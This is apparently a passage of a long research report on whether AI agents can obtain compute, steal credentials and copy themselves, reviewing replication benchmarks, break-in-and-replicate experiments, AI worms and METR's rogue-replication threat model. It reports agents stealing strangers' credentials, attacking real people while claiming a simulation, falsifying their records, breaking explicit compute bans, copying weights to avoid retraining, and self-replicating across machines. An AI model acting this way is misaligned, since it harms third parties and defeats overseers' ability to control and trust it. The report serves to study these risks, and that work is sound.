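Anthropic's assessment of its own incidents also found no sign that the agents had goals beyond the assigned exercise or tried to evade oversight. Mythos 5's search for money shows how an agent that keeps to its task can seek resources several steps removed from it. The model looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address so that it could open an account on PyPI. When it found a free email provider, it no longer needed the phone number.

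Anthropic blames recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm, and biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. During its incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly claimed that it was on a simulated internet. When Anthropic showed the same outputs to separate instances of the model, one at a time and without the preceding context, those instances were much more likely to interpret the outputs as signs of a real system. The model was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

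An agent whose biased reasoning convinces it that nothing is real can count both the harm and the lack of permission as zero in the inequality, even though it still cares about both. This makes it hard to infer a model's motive from what it writes. Mythos 5 sometimes noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, which suggests that the difference mattered little to it.

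Anthropic's evidence on training is weaker than OpenAI's. Anthropic found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise as training went on, so its training tasks do not seem to reward biased reasoning directly. This doesn't rule out that training rewarded recklessness, because the result concerns only biased reasoning. Anthropic found no single root cause, but adding more training aimed at good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

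### An outlier or a warning?

OpenAI describes the July incident as misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario". It attributes the behaviour to a rare coincidence of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. Preliminary follow-up experiments give this some support, because models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure outside their task when they ran with the instructions and harness that OpenAI uses in its coding product. A strong general drive to acquire access would probably not respond so much to a change of instructions and harness.

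Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the incident for METR, reads it very differently. Writing in a personal capacity, she said the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier. She cited the number of agents, their cooperation on long projects, and their efforts to falsify their own records. She also thought in August that frontier agents would probably be able to set up a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months.

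OpenAI and Cotra are partly talking about different things. OpenAI is describing how unusual the conditions were, while Cotra is describing how far the behaviour had moved and where another jump of the same size could lead. "Halfway to takeover" is a judgement, and there is no agreed scale for measuring it. Cotra says the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky, and METR found that they were trying to fool an automated scorer and only rarely considered deceiving people.

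But "outlier" understates the risk in OpenAI's research environment. Unsolved tasks made up more than a fifth of the test, and OpenAI admits that broken tasks are hard to avoid in training. It had trained the main model to persist, and agents had been improvising ways to communicate with each other since May. With tens of thousands of agents running at once, even a rare combination of conditions is likely to occur somewhere. The word fits OpenAI's products better, because agents there have different instructions and an ordinary user is unlikely to run thousands of them on an impossible task.

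### What would separate the two explanations?

Both explanations predict that an agent may steal a key to finish a blocked task, so more cases of that kind will not distinguish between them. Anthropic's Siren test cannot distinguish between them either, because its bait always helps with the task.

A better test would give the agent a task it can easily finish within the rules and leave nearby a credential that is useless for that task but valuable later, such as the login to an account that would pay for more compute next week. An agent that wants access for some longer-term goal would have a reason to take the credential, while one that has only learned to get past obstacles would not, because nothing is blocking its task.

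Even with this result, the agent might have taken the credential out of habit, like the agent that collected keys and ignored the chests. To check, researchers could add a credential that has visibly expired. An agent that reasons about usefulness should leave it alone, but one acting from habit may try it anyway.

Developers could also test the training explanation directly by training two copies of a model on the same tasks. In one run, they would repair every broken task and withhold rewards for unauthorised access. If that copy misused credentials far less often than the other, rewards would be the main cause. If it misused them about as often, the behaviour would have to come from somewhere else, such as the model's own reasoning or the text it first learned from.

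The July runs could not show what an agent does with spare time and access, because an agent normally stopped running once it submitted its answer. In the closest case, a group of agents set up scripts to send information about the scorer to the board after the agents had shut down. They could not benefit from the results, so they were not working only for their own scores, but they were still trying to help other agents score well on the same test. The instrumental argument would have much stronger support if an agent finished its task, kept running, and began to collect compute or credentials that neither it nor its peers needed for any assigned task.

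## How is the ability to acquire resources and replicate tested?

Researchers have tested whether agents can gather compute for later use far more than whether they are inclined to. Since 2023 they have told agents to rent servers, copy models onto them and keep them running, and scored the results. Scores have risen steeply, but many of the tests give the agent its access at the start, and few include an owner who might notice and revoke that access.

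### The 2023 pilot

The first of these tests was the pilot by Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals, which later became METR. Their threshold, autonomous replication and adaptation, does not require the agent to steal its own weights, because they wanted the threshold to be useful even if a person had already leaked or stolen the weights.

Researchers built four agents, three on GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and ran each on 12 tasks. The easiest tasks included finding an email account's password in a file system. The hardest included obtaining a student volunteer's university login by phishing. In that task, a human overseer intercepted the emails and played the student.

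The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing task, a GPT-4 agent researched a different person with the target's name, made an unconvincing login page, and got stuck trying to sign up for web hosting. The Claude agent had to make sure that its harness would restart after a crash. While testing its solution, it issued a command that would have shut down the real harness if it had been on that machine.

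Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from the threshold, but that the tests could not rule out the next generation reaching it. They had already seen ability rise as a side effect of OpenAI training GPT-4 to be helpful and harmless. The released version completed three more tasks than an earlier version.

The models often refused to go on, so the overseers rewrote the refusals to keep the agents working. In the phishing run they did this ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions. The Claude agent sometimes objected even to using credentials that the researchers had given it. The results therefore show what the agents could do when overseers rewrote their refusals, but are weak evidence of what they would have done without that intervention.

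### Testing the parts or the whole

The pilot tested separate skills that a replicating agent would need. Later researchers have either done the same or tested the whole sequence at once.

Tests of separate skills are most useful for ruling out replication, because an agent that can't do a necessary step probably can't replicate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, makes this argument for its own set of tests, RepliBench. But AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a model with a perfect score might fail to replicate in the real world, and might never try.

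Suppose that replication has four stages and an agent succeeds at each 60% of the time. If any failure ends the run, the agent completes all four stages only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). If it can try each stage twice, and the tries are independent, the figure rises to about 50%. An agent's chance of replicating therefore depends heavily on whether it can retry, which separate scores for each skill don't show.

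Testing the whole sequence measures the overall success rate directly, including the effect of any mistakes between steps. But researchers usually have to simplify the environment to make such a test safe and practical, and if the agent fails early, they learn nothing about how it would handle the later steps. Fudan University, Anthropic and the nonprofit Palisade Research have all run such tests.

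### RepliBench

*RepliBench*, published by AISI in 2025, divides replication into four domains, with 86 tasks grouped into 20 families. Black, Stickland and colleagues used these tasks to test five frontier models. The examples and most of the detailed results below come from AISI's *RepliBench* post.

| Domain | Example task | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud account, or pass an identity check | Good at renting machines and handling cryptocurrency, but failed the identity check |
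| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights out of a protected environment | Succeeded against simple security, struggled against more realistic defences |
| Replicating onto compute | Start a copy on another machine that can then copy itself again | Struggled |
| Persistence | Keep control of a network of machines | Struggled to set up anything robust and lasting |

AISI ran everything in a sandbox and replaced outside services with simulated ones where it could. In the cloud account task, for example, the agent had to pass simulated email and text-message verification. Models were good at using cloud providers' websites and choosing a machine of the right size. They also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money.

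The identity check was a simple version of the "Know Your Customer" checks that financial companies use to verify customers' identities. An agent had to fabricate a photograph and a matching identity document. Every model failed, often because it drew a crude card from scratch. AISI expected scores to improve substantially with newer image generators, so these failures are weak evidence about models released since.

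An agent that uses a stolen account avoids the identity check, because the account's owner has already passed it. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July 2026, when they used strangers' Hugging Face credentials instead of their own accounts. RepliBench may therefore underestimate how easily an agent willing to steal could obtain compute, at least until the owner notices.

### What pass@10 measures

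The best model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest variants it did so on nine. These scores use pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10

A model that succeeds in 20% of its attempts fails all ten attempts about 11% of the time (0.8^10), so its pass@10 is 89%. A model needs to succeed in about one attempt in 15 to reach a pass@10 of 50%.

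Pass@10 is a reasonable measure when an agent can fail without consequences. An agent that fills in a sign-up form wrongly can usually try again. But if its first clumsy use of a stolen credential makes the owner revoke it, the agent gets only one attempt, and its chance of success is 7% or 20% instead of 50% or 89%. Pass@10 is also useful only if someone can tell which attempt worked. In AISI's tests, models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without having taken any action, so an agent on its own might treat a failed attempt as a success and stop.

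### The rise from 5% to 60%

According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%.

These success rates are averaged over ten attempts, a stricter measure than pass@10, so they can't be compared directly with the 15 out of 20 families. The 60% also averages tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. Models were still best at obtaining compute and money, and weaker at setting up copies and keeping them running. An agent that needs all of these skills is limited mainly by its weakest ones.

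AISI thought models were unlikely to replicate successfully under real conditions at that time. It also said it might be underestimating their abilities, because it didn't always build the best harness for them or let them use as much inference as they could have.

### Tests of the whole sequence

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models whose weights anyone can download. They left out closed models because a copied agent would still depend on the developer's server.

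Researchers told each agent to copy itself into a separate container on the same physical server. The agent had to log in, transfer its weights and harness, install any missing software, and start a copy that could answer a message. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials. The two best models succeeded in 70% of trials. A model small enough to run on a personal computer, with only 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), succeeded in 30%.

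The count of eleven out of 32 models is as generous a measure as pass@10, because a model needed only one success in ten trials to be counted. But ten trials can miss a weak ability. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of failing all ten, so some of the other 21 models may also be able to succeed occasionally.

Pan and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google had reported much weaker results for more capable models, and suspect that those companies' tests did not bring out the models' full abilities. But the tasks also differed. Pan and colleagues gave the agent a GPU and included the login details in its instructions, so it had to deal with an authentication system but never had to find a credential or pay for anything.

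Anthropic has since tested newer models. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and stronger models could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. Nolan (2026) describes the main test in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Anthropic set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and placed an AI program on one of them, which had to copy itself to the other machines and start a working model on each. GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

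Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Tests of separate skills can easily miss this weakness. The models did better when earlier copies left notes for later ones. The success rate for setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

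Anthropic also ran a version of Google's Gemma 4 slowly across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. A model that can run on cheap household devices does not need a cloud account, so the limits on stolen cloud credentials would not apply to it.

Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". He objected that Anthropic's own software had launched the programs, that they had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines did not require a login. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that Anthropic had removed some security steps. The result is good evidence that GLM-5.2 can install and run a model on machines that are open to it, but not that it can get into closed machines, where credentials would matter.

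### Would an agent replicate without being told to?

Pan and colleagues also ran a test in which they didn't tell the agent to replicate. They gave an agent running Qwen2.5-72B a file saying that it would be permanently shut down and replaced by a new version. They asked it to analyse the file and try to keep the system running throughout the upgrade. The agent copied itself to another machine.

Pan and colleagues correctly call this replication without explicit instructions, but the agent's instructions did ask for continuous operation, and making a copy is one way to provide it. A single staged case also can't show how often a model would do this.

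Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. They put agents based on 21 models in charge of a service on a computer cluster and did not mention replication. In one situation, the agent had to cope with a surge in demand. In the other, an automated process kept shutting down copies of the service, and the agent had to keep it available. Each model had ten trials in each situation.

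Some copying was the right solution in both situations, so Zhang and colleagues counted how often an agent made more copies than it needed. They call this the overuse rate. The results for some of the models are:

| Model | Overuse during a surge in demand | Overuse when copies were shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
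| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half the models showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. The table suggests that this tendency depends at least as much on the situation as on the model, since Claude Sonnet 4 looks the safest in one column and the most dangerous in the other.

It is also unclear how well these figures measure a wish to survive. The agents had permission to manage the cluster, and starting extra copies of a busy service is ordinary administration. An agent that starts six copies where three would do may just have misjudged how many were needed. In the shutdown situation, Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that moves to a new, separate deployment as escaping, but their scoring treated this as the only way to complete the task. The same problem affects a case in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*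 (2026), in which an agent tried to restore the lost copies and created a separate deployment when that didn't work.

For the closed models, a copy included only the agent's software, which ran on the cluster while the model stayed on its developer's servers.

In a variation on the surge test that comes closer to unauthorised use of compute, Zhang and colleagues told the agents that they were not permitted to use any cluster resources, which conflicted with the task. Under this rule, o4-mini copied itself in two of ten trials, down from nine. When the researchers also threatened to shut the agent down if it failed, the number rose to three. Zhang and colleagues see a worrying tendency to ignore limits when survival is at stake, but one extra trial could easily be chance.

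They also write that the Claude models stopped replicating completely under the ban, but their figures show this only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in all ten trials, with and without the threat. If those figures are right, the model broke an explicit rule about compute every time, even when nothing threatened it. This is more consistent with agents breaking rules to finish blocked tasks than with a drive for self-preservation.

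In its December 2025 report, AISI said there was not yet evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The strength of that finding depends on how thoroughly AISI looked for such attempts. It searched more than 2,700 test transcripts for signs that models were deliberately underperforming, but it does not describe a similar search for replication attempts.

### How well do the tests match real conditions?

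Most of these tests give the agent access it would otherwise have to obtain. Kinniment and colleagues provided accounts, Pan and colleagues provided login details, and Anthropic removed the login. The tests are therefore a poor guide to whether an agent could start from nothing, but a reasonable guide to what it could do just after stealing a working credential, when it would have much the same access.

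Pan and colleagues' agents did not face a cloud company that might close the account or an owner who might revoke the login, so the test does not cover what happens once somebody notices them. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark for self-replication, criticises earlier experiments for often leaving out persistence and giving too little weight to practical limits, such as paying for compute. A forum post about *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, an earlier paper by the Fudan group, accepts that the agents copied themselves but points out that they did not technically meet METR's threshold.

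Simulated services leave out other difficulties because they contain only the obstacles their designers thought to include. In the 2023 pilot, which used real websites, one agent ran into a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. The overseer ended that browsing session, and the agent never completed the task.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In RepliBench, some noticed that their environment was simulated and then refused to complete the task, which would make their scores understate their abilities.

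Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. During a cybersecurity test by AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

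A model's stated belief that it is being tested is a weak reason to dismiss its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The same caution should apply to replication tests, because an agent that copies itself without permission and says that none of it is real might give the same explanation on a real network.

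## Can an agent with stolen logins set up a working copy of itself?

Some agents can use a stolen login to set up a working copy of themselves in a laboratory, provided that they have weights to copy and the login opens a machine with a large enough GPU. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) made the agent obtain the login itself, which most earlier tests had supplied. They did more than 1,000 runs at Palisade Research, and believe their experiment was the first in which a model broke into a machine and then installed a full copy of itself there.

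They were measuring whether agents could do this and not whether agents would choose to, since they told every agent to do it.

### What the agents had to do

In most runs, one container on a GPU server held the agent and another ran a web application that the researchers had deliberately built with a weakness. They gave the agent a single prompt and no help after that. They instructed it to take control of the target and get a working model and harness running there, without asking questions. The prompt named the target but did not describe the weakness.

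A run had four main milestones: the agent obtained a login, entered the machine, moved the weights there, and got the copy to answer a request. A run counted as a success only if it reached the last milestone. The copy did not also have to copy itself.

Air and colleagues tested four open-weight Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and three versions each of Claude Opus and GPT-5. With Claude and GPT, a single agent did the whole job. The Qwen agents split the work because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The first agent obtained the login, then started a second to do the copying.

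### How often they succeeded

These are the results against the first target. The success rates leave out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Share of runs refused | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 47 | 0 | 0% |
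| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56% | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 62% | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4% | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0% | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19% | 48 | 16 | 33% |

The number after the hyphen in a Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The smallest of the four models did best, and it also belongs to the newer generation.

The rates are rough because each model had so few runs. A standard 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4 is about 20% to 50%, so its tie with Qwen3.6-27B could easily be a coincidence. Opus 4.6's interval, about 65% to 90%, is clearly higher than either model's. The models also used different harnesses, so comparisons within a family are more reliable than comparisons between families.

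Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring ability, but it hides how often a model declined. Counting refusals, GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in only 15% of its runs, and Qwen3.5-122B in 7%.

The refusal rate also varied widely between targets. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs against the first target, none of the 114 runs against the second, and 78% of runs against the third. Air and colleagues suspect that the third target's name, which appeared in the prompt, made the model more likely to refuse. If a name can change the refusal rate that much, refusals are weak protection. Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it not to refuse.

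### What happened once an agent had a login

Qwen3.6-27B obtained a login in 28 of 48 runs (58%) and went on to produce a working copy in 16 of those 28 (57%), for an overall success rate of 33%. The 57% figure is more useful here because it covers only runs in which the agent already had a stolen login.

| Model | Login obtained | Machine entered | Weights moved | Copy answering | Working copies per login |
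|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 29 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 29 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 34 | 31 | 9 | 9 | 26% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 57% |

Across the ten models in this test, agents obtained a login in 366 of the 428 runs without a refusal but produced a working copy in only 78. Of the 350 runs that failed, 288 (82%) failed after the agent had a login. Only two models failed more often before obtaining a login than after. Qwen3.6-27B failed 20 times before and 12 times after, and Qwen3.5-35B obtained a login in only 10 of 25 runs.

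Nearly all the improvement in the Claude and GPT models also came in the later steps. All three versions of Opus obtained a login in almost every run. Opus 4 usually failed to move the weights. Opus 4.5 usually moved them and started the software that runs the model, but in 20 of the 26 runs that got that far, the copy never answered. Opus 4.6 mostly solved this problem too. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 obtained logins in 123 of 132 runs but produced no working copies.

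Among the smaller Qwen models, the share of runs that obtained a login rose from 40% with Qwen3.5-35B to 87% with Qwen3.6-35B, and the number of copies rose from none to four.

Some failures had little to do with installing a model. Qwen3.5-122B had full control of the target in 30 runs but started the second agent in only 15, and nine of those 15 (60%) ended in a working copy. Qwen3.6-27B started the second agent in 27 runs, and 16 of those (59%) ended in a working copy. The two models did about equally well once the second agent was running, so most of the gap between them came from how often they started it. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the second agent started to it running out of room for text or to transfers timing out. A better harness might fix both problems without any improvement in the model.

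### Whose copy is it?

The Claude and GPT agents were tested on copying another model, Qwen3.5-122B, because their own weights stayed on Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers. The researchers put Qwen's weights on the starting machine for the agents to install. The 81% is therefore the rate at which Opus 4.6 could set up Qwen, not itself. Air and colleagues use it to estimate how often open-weight models will be able to copy themselves once they are as capable as Opus 4.6.

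The Qwen agents copied their own weights and harness. In some runs, the agent worked out that the model was on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there instead of transferring the files from the starting machine. Nobody had suggested this, and Opus 4.6 did it most often.

A closed model would still have to steal its own weights first, and there is some evidence that one might try. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, in which Claude 3 Opus learned from training documents that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model took a staged opportunity to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Because the opportunity was staged, the experiment measures willingness and provides little evidence of whether a model could get past a developer's real security.

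### Copies that make further copies

A copy is more worrying if it can make another. Air and colleagues tested whether one could by saving the state of a machine on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself, then starting that copy against a new target with a different weakness. It succeeded in 10 of 114 runs (9%). At the third target, 6 of the 94 runs without a refusal succeeded.

The agents again broke in easily, obtaining logins in 108 of the 114 runs and 93 of the 94. The falling success rates don't show that copies become less capable than the original, because the targets differed and a copy has the same weights. The rates may also have fallen because the agents' improvised installations were harder to work from.

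In the best-known result, an AI model copied itself from one rented machine to the next across four countries. Researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. The model broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each, without human help. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

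This shows that a chain is possible but doesn't establish how often one would succeed. If every hop had the 33% success rate that Qwen3.6-27B achieved against the first target, about 4% of attempts would complete three hops. In a version of the container test where each copy had to launch the next agent itself, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16.

Palisade also built a simulator that extrapolates from these results. In the simulator, Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Palisade calls this figure an upper limit, because the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets.

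The figure is even less realistic because the simulator seems to give every copy Opus 4.6's 81% success rate. A population that grows by 81% every 45 minutes reaches about 13,000 after 12 hours. But the copies that Opus 4.6 made were of Qwen3.5-122B, which had a success rate of 19%. At that rate, there would be about 16 copies after 12 hours.

### What hardware does a copy need?

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in GPU memory, with some room left for the text it is working on. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 GB. Air and colleagues ran it on two 80 GB H100 GPUs, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. The three smaller Qwen models each ran on a single 80 GB A100, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

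Running a copy of Qwen3.6-27B would therefore cost $24 to $48 a day, and running a copy of Qwen3.5-122B would cost $120 to $192. Either could run on a stolen cloud account for a long time before the bill approached the sums in the reported thefts. The machine that Sysdig's intruder briefly rented could have held eight copies of Qwen3.6-27B. But setting up one copy took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's experiment, far longer than the intruder kept the machine.

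Air and colleagues say the two newer small models could also run on high-end consumer graphics cards. This is plausible, because a compressed version of a 27-billion-parameter model can take up less than 20 GB, but they tested the models only on data-centre GPUs. Compression can also make a model less accurate, which could matter in a task with this many steps.

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what Claude or GPT models need to run. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, says a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present because it needs too many resources. He is probably right about machines an agent might happen to find. Resources are less of an obstacle to a rogue deployment inside an AI company, where the hardware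 and the weights are already in place.

### Easy targets and no defenders

Air and colleagues deliberately made the break-in easy. Each target had a single, simple weakness and none of the defences a company would normally have, such as a web application firewall or software that detects intruders. Each target also stored a login to its own machine where an agent could read it after exploiting the weakness. Real web applications rarely do this, so a real intruder would usually need more steps to get from the application to the machine.

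These simplifications matter less for the share of logins that led to a copy, because that share measures only what happened after the break-in. A more important simplification for that figure is that the login gave full control of an unmonitored machine with suitable GPUs and enough disk space. Many stolen logins, such as the Hugging Face user tokens that OpenAI's agents found, give much less access.

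The agents also did not have to look for a target, because the prompt named it. Few internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, and Air and colleagues think, but did not test, that finding one that is also vulnerable is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild.

The rates might also have been higher if the researchers had trained a model for the task or tuned their harnesses to a particular Qwen model. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the best agents can probably now exceed 81% on these targets.

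Watkins objects mainly to how people have read the result. He thinks the agent carried out a series of fairly standard intrusion steps, and he considers criminals using such agents a more immediate danger than a model acting alone. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School calls it "more a worm with a planner attached, not consciousness scaling". A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Neither disputes the measurements, and Casanova-Mazet regards the rise from 6% to 81% within a year as new.

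Experts quoted by Live Science also say that moving so much data across a monitored network would look suspicious. Air and colleagues agree that defenders could in principle detect the large transfers and GPU activity, but say both are routine at organisations that work with AI models. They add that organisations take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder, while making a copy takes less than an hour.

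Both sides have a point, but about different networks. A 119 GB transfer would stand out in an accountant's office, but that office is unlikely to have an H100. The machines that could hold a copy mostly belong to organisations where people download models every day, so the transfer would stand out less there. But those organisations pay a lot for their GPUs and may notice one running work that nobody assigned.

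### Later experiments

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), published a month after Palisade's report, describes a larger test by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere. They built a worm around an open-weight model that fits on one GPU and released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices. The worm had no advance information about the machines' weaknesses. In 15 seven-day runs, it gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 machines and put working copies of itself on 20.4 of them.

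Once the worm had taken over a machine, it copied itself there 88% of the time, compared with 57% per login for Qwen3.6-27B. Two things made the worm's task easier. The researchers gave the agent purpose-built tools for installing a copy, because it kept making errors without them. Also, on a machine with no GPU, the copy was only the harness, which sent its requests to a model on another machine the worm had taken over. Most of these copies would stop working if they lost contact with the few machines that had GPUs.

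According to Guan and colleagues, attacks that depended on credentials were unreliable because they worked only if the agent had already found the right credential, usually on another machine. The researchers also barred the worm from using any API keys or cloud accounts, so the experiment does not measure how much those would have helped.

The worm was much slower than Palisade's chain, taking about five days to reach half the network. Palisade's agents had one named target with one simple weakness, while the worm had to identify each of 33 machines and find a way in. This supports the view that finding and entering machines would take most of the time outside a laboratory. Even so, every machine on the network had at least one weakness, and none ran antivirus or other active defences.

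Anthropic's October experiment used hardware far weaker than an A100. Zhou and Freeman found that a 9-billion-parameter model could get another model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. This suggests that quite small models are becoming able to install a model, the step at which Opus 4 and GPT-5 mostly failed, at least when the model they install is also small.

Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, notes that the 26-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's 15 TV boxes produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes about 21 minutes. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, reports the researchers' estimate that two million hijacked devices of this kind would together provide about as much computing power as 40 H100s.

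According to the same article, the model that GLM-5.2 spread in Anthropic's main test had only 8 billion parameters, so GLM-5.2 was installing a smaller model than itself, much as Opus 4.6 had installed Qwen. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that the test did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere. The objection is fair, and Saxton quotes the researchers as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Palisade's chain comes closer to self-replication because Qwen3.6-27B moved its own weights at every hop and each new copy did the next break-in, although it needed a data-centre GPU at every stop.

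## Could copies of an agent sustain themselves on stolen access?

Palisade's researchers stopped their chain of copies while the last copy was still working, and no machine's owner had tried to remove any of the copies. Outside a laboratory, a copy on a stolen machine runs only until somebody notices it, so the copies have to find new machines at least as fast as they lose old ones. Stolen access could plausibly keep a few copies of an open-weight model running for days or weeks. A large and lasting population would probably need either an income or a foothold inside an AI company.

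### METR's rogue replication threat model

A threat model is an account of how a particular harm could come about. METR published one for "rogue replication" in November 2024, describing how AI agents could become a large population that no human controls:

1. The weights of a capable model get loose, for example because somebody steals or publishes them.
2. Agents running on those weights earn or steal money.
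3. They use the money to obtain compute.
4. They avoid attempts to shut them down.
5. They use spare resources to start more copies, and their number grows.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, defines rogue replication similarly and adds that the population continues after its original task ends. An agent with a stolen cloud account could skip the second step.

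For agents that do need money, METR considered business email fraud, in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier to get a company to pay into the wrong account. It estimated that 5% of this market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Agents might never win that share, because they would be competing with human criminals, who could run the same leaked model.

METR's researchers disagreed about whether such a population would grow past the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Air and colleagues put the rental price of an H100 at $2.50 to $4 an hour, so 10,000 of them would cost about $220 million to $350 million a year, roughly what the hypothetical fraud would earn. To pass that mark on fraud alone, the agents would have to win roughly the full 5%, spend nearly all of it on compute, and keep finding companies willing to rent to them. A population a tenth of that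 size would need only $22 million to $35 million a year, which is much easier to imagine.

METR gave this threat a lower priority than others. That ranking is reasonable because every step has to succeed and somebody is likely to oppose most of them. Criminals with the same weights could also commit the same fraud without waiting for an agent to initiate it. Air and colleagues likewise say that an agent acting on its own faces barriers that a worm released by humans does not.

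METR's later work on rogue agents has concentrated on those inside AI companies, which is consistent with that ranking. Cotra is more alarmed. Speaking for herself in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". But the incident began on OpenAI's own systems, so it is better evidence about the danger from agents inside a company than from a population of agents that sustains itself through fraud.

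### Stolen and purchased compute compared

| | Stolen access | Purchased compute |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the agent | The effort of getting the credential | About $1 to $2 an hour for an A100, $2.50 to $4 for an H100 |
| Size | Limited by the account's quota; the largest reported thefts total about $1 million | Limited by the agent's money and the seller's identity checks |
| How long it lasts | Up to about three weeks in the best-documented case | As long as the agent pays and the seller has no objection |
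| Who might notice | The account's owner, from the bill, and the provider | The seller, banks, and the victims of any fraud that paid for it |

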